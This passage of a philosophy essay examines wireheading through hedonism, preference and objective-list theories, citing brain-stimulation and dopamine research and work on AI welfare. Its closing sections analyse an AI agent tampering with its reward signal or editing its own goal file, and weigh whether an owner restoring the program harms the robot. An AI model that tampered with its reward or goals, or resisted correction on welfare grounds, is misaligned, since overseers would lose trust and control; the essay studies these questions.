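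A hedonist who pursues her own pleasure is more like a utility maximiser that cares about experience than like a reward maximiser, so the distinction between the two maximisers does not match the one between preference theorists and hedonists. A utility function can depend on any feature of the world, including people's experiences. If u(s) is the amount of pleasure the agent feels in state s, the utility maximiser enters Nozick's machine. It would still refuse a device that only displayed a false reading of its pleasure, which the reward maximiser would accept.

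The footnote also describes a machine that makes its user useless to the real world. Nozick tried to rule out that concern by letting everyone else plug in too. If an agent refuses to plug in because the rooms would stay dirty, its refusal is not evidence of whether contact with reality is good for the agent.

What someone would choose can also differ from what would be good for her. Tomasik gives a formula for a parent who counts her own happiness in full and each of her two children's at half. Suppose her happiness is 5 outside the machine and 10 inside it, while each child's is 8 if she stays out and 2 if she enters. Staying out scores 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 and entering scores 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, so she stays out. A hedonist about well-being can accept this and say that the machine would have been better for the mother, who reasonably gave up that benefit for her children.

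### Whether reward is pleasure

The zero point of a reward signal is often arbitrary. This is one reason to doubt that reward is something like pleasure, although the comparison with the experience machine also suggests that it is. Suppose two robots work for the same fixed number of steps. The first gets 1 for each step on which a room is clean and 0 otherwise, while the second gets 0 for a clean room and −1 otherwise. The same behaviour is best for both, because every possible total is lower by the same amount for the second robot. If positive reward were pleasure and negative reward pain, the first robot would never suffer, the second would never enjoy anything, and a designer could turn the first robot's life into the second's by subtracting 1 from each reward.

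Pleasure seems different. On Crisp's account, the person's own preferences fix its zero point, and nobody else can move it by choosing a different scale.

Research on brains gives another reason for doubt. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* divides reward into wanting, liking and learning. A reward signal in reinforcement learning plays a part in learning, and also in something like wanting if the agent makes plans to obtain the signal. But the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't require the agent to like the signal.

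### Electrodes in rats and people

Olds and Milner noticed in 1953 that rats returned to the part of an enclosure where they had received a current in the septal area, deep in the forebrain. The researchers then let rats deliver the current themselves. Rats in later experiments pressed a lever several thousand times an hour. In a 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until exhausted, while those with electrodes in the telencephalon slowed sharply after four to eight hours. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats that ran uphill over hurdles or endured electric shocks to reach the lever. When rats could choose between food and stimulation for a limited time each day, some went without food to the point of starvation.

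These experiments measure how hard a rat will work, not how much it enjoys the result. Animals that work to start the current often also work to stop it.

People can report how electrical brain stimulation feels. The American psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in patients' brains in the 1950s. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two patients who could stimulate themselves, and concludes that patients will do so at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. A year later, Heath reported that stimulating the septal region had caused varying degrees of sexual arousal in 54 patients. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, researchers disagree about whether such stimulation gave pleasure or only a craving for more.

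Other reports do mention pleasure. In 1972, a patient known as B-19 described pleasure, alertness and warmth, and protested whenever the researchers took the device away. In *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*, two patients reported euphoria when doctors stimulated the amygdala, and one laughed and said he "could do this all day". A patient described in 1986 is harder to classify. She stimulated herself at home for whole days, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

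The human evidence is limited because it comes from small numbers of people who were already ill, and some of the results were hard to reproduce. Ethicists have also strongly criticised the early experiments. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* recounts that septal stimulation made some of Heath's patients feel well and relieved pain in a few, but that another doctor, Gol, controlled pain in only one of six patients. The reports suggest that electrodes can produce pleasure, but that frequent pressing is poor evidence of it.

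### Wanting without liking

Research on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, provides better evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately. In the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe experiments that changed their minds.

The experiments used facial reactions as a sign of liking. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* explains that human infants, other primates and rodents have similar reactions to pleasant tastes, such as licking their lips at something sweet, and to unpleasant ones, such as gaping at something bitter. If dopamine produced the pleasure of sweetness, rats without it should show less liking.

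In some rats, the researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. The rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths, they still reacted as though they liked it. After training that made the taste aversive, they reacted with disgust instead, so their reactions were not fixed responses to sugar. Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without increasing their signs of liking it.

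Studies of people provide similar evidence. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and patients who had become apathetic about rewards still gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. In another study, cocaine users could press either of two buttons, one for saline and one for a dose of cocaine too low to produce any feeling or detectable effect on the heart. They said both buttons delivered saline and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

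Liking seems to depend on much smaller areas of the brain, which researchers call hedonic hotspots. Certain drugs injected into these areas increase the signs of liking. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that this system is more fragile than the one for wanting, which may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

A facial reaction is itself a proxy for pleasure, and most of the animal experiments concern taste. Robinson and Berridge are also reviewing their own theory. But the rats' reactions, the patients' ratings and the drug users' choices are all evidence against using effort to measure pleasure.

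This helps the hedonist with real cases of wireheading. A rat that presses a lever until it collapses may be getting little pleasure. If so, premise 2 is false and the hedonist can agree that the rat's life is going badly. She has to defend wireheading only when the electrode really does maximise pleasure, and nobody has built such an electrode.

For preference theorists, the cocaine users are a real case like Parfit's addictive drug. If any tendency to pursue something counts as a preference, the low dose satisfied a preference and so did them some good, although they felt nothing and did not know they had received it. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a later proposal by Heathwood that avoids this result. He distinguishes being disposed to seek something from being genuinely attracted to it, and counts only attraction. The proposal seems right about the cocaine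 users, but it does not help with a drug or operation that makes people genuinely attracted to whatever they get.

### The case for engineered happiness

Some hedonists think an improved kind of wireheading would be desirable. The philosopher David Pearce has argued since the 1990s that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering and make great happiness normal. In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez-Emilsson (2016) draws on Pearce's work and argues that the usual objections apply only to wireheading done badly.

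One mistake is to ignore how the brain compensates for pleasure. Many drugs have less effect with repeated use and leave the user anxious or depressed afterwards. Gómez-Emilsson thinks electrodes avoid these problems, but notes that some people who have them neglect everything else. Another mistake is to pursue only one kind of pleasure. He distinguishes the fast euphoria of stimulants and anticipation, the slow euphoria of opioids and hugs, and a spiritual kind that concerns how someone sees life as a whole. A person with only fast euphoria might repeat the same activity for many hours and lose interest in her future.

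He also worries about competition from minds he calls pure replicators, which do not care how any experience feels and put all their resources into surviving and reproducing. If happy people did nothing useful, such minds might displace them.

His alternative is a cycle in which each kind of euphoria temporarily weakens itself and makes the next kind easier to feel. Two imaginary wireheads, Leona and Link, work with great energy in the morning, are creative in the afternoon and relax deeply at night. They always feel better than neutral, but still understand their surroundings and never feel compelled to stay in one state.

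This is a serious reply to anyone who objects to wireheading because wireheads are addicted, useless or short-lived, since Leona and Link are none of these. But suppose Link dies. Leona must stay above neutral, so she can't grieve in any way that hurts. A hedonist may say that grief would only have added to her losses. A critic may reply that being badly hurt by a friend's death is part of having loved him, and that Leona's friendship was worth less if Link's death could not hurt her badly. They again disagree about whether anything besides pleasure is good for her.

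Gómez-Emilsson's reasons for keeping wireheads well informed and useful are also partly economic. Wireheads need an accurate picture of the world to survive in it, and he hopes they can earn a living by discovering new pleasant states and telling others how to reach them. Someone who likes the proposal because Leona and Link learn things and help people may value knowledge and friendship for their own sake. The technology does not exist. Gómez-Emilsson expects the research to cost billions of dollars and imagines it continuing over the coming centuries.

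### Tampering by a system that has well-being

Tampering can be good or bad for an AI system only if the system can have well-being. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing systems may have it. Their main examples are language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals. In one simulated town, an agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. On many theories of mind, a stored goal that guides behaviour in this way is a desire. If satisfied desires are good for whoever has them, a successful party was good for the agent.

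Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also think that language agents could have some of the goods on objective lists, such as knowledge. On hedonism, they say, the answer depends on what pleasure is. Language agents probably have none if it is a particular feeling, but they might if it is an attitude. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, for example, holds that pleasure is the representation of an increase in the overall satisfaction of one's desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that language agents could come closer to meeting this condition with a small change, such as having the language model assess after each action how far that action had advanced the agent's goals.

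On Schroeder's account, tampering might produce real pleasure, because an agent that falsified its assessment would represent an increase in satisfaction that had not happened. A hedonist who accepts the account would have to say that editing a stored state benefited the agent, which comes close to the reading claim. The edited state would still have to play its normal role in the agent's thinking, so typing a large number into an unused file would produce no pleasure.

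Language agents also make it very easy to tamper with preferences. Suppose the rooms are dirty and an agent has a file containing the sentence "You desire that the rooms are clean". If the agent records that the rooms are clean, it has a false belief and an unsatisfied desire. If it instead changes "clean" to "dirty" in that sentence, its desire is satisfied. This is Forrester's operation carried out by editing one word. A theory that adds up satisfied preferences implies that the agent is now better off, whereas one that uses the agent's earlier preferences implies that it is worse off.

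Many people will object that nothing can be good or bad for a system that feels nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply by imagining a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. Suppose satisfying its desires does it no good. If it then acquired a single, permanent experience of a plain white visual field, it would be conscious, but it is hard to believe that satisfying its desires would now benefit it. They also argue that someone's life can improve while she is unconscious if something she wants happens.

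A critic can answer that the right kind of consciousness is needed, such as the ability to feel that something matters, and that a white field doesn't provide it. The sleeper has that ability even when she is not using it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object to requiring only a capacity for consciousness, because a being might never use that capacity. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, defends the requirement and points out that it has guided research on animal welfare. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) argues that the leading versions of all three families of theory do not imply that current AI systems have well-being.

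The table applies the theories to a robot that edits its program, with pleasure understood as a feeling.

| Theory | If the robot feels nothing | If the robot has experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Neither good nor bad for it | Good for it only if the edit increases its pleasure overall |
| Preference theory | As for a robot with experiences, unless preferences must involve feeling to count | Bad for it if it wants clean rooms; good for it if it wants a high score for its own sake |
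| Objective list theory | It misses an achievement, if a robot without feelings can benefit from one | It misses an achievement, but any pleasure it gains is good for it |

The owner will want to restore the original program in all these cases. If the robot wants a high score for its own sake and its preferences count, the repair benefits her at the robot's expense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that people should be extremely cautious while uncertain about such matters, and that it would be wrong to make an AI system worse off without an offsetting benefit. Four clean rooms might be enough, but the owner would have to weigh them against the robot's loss.
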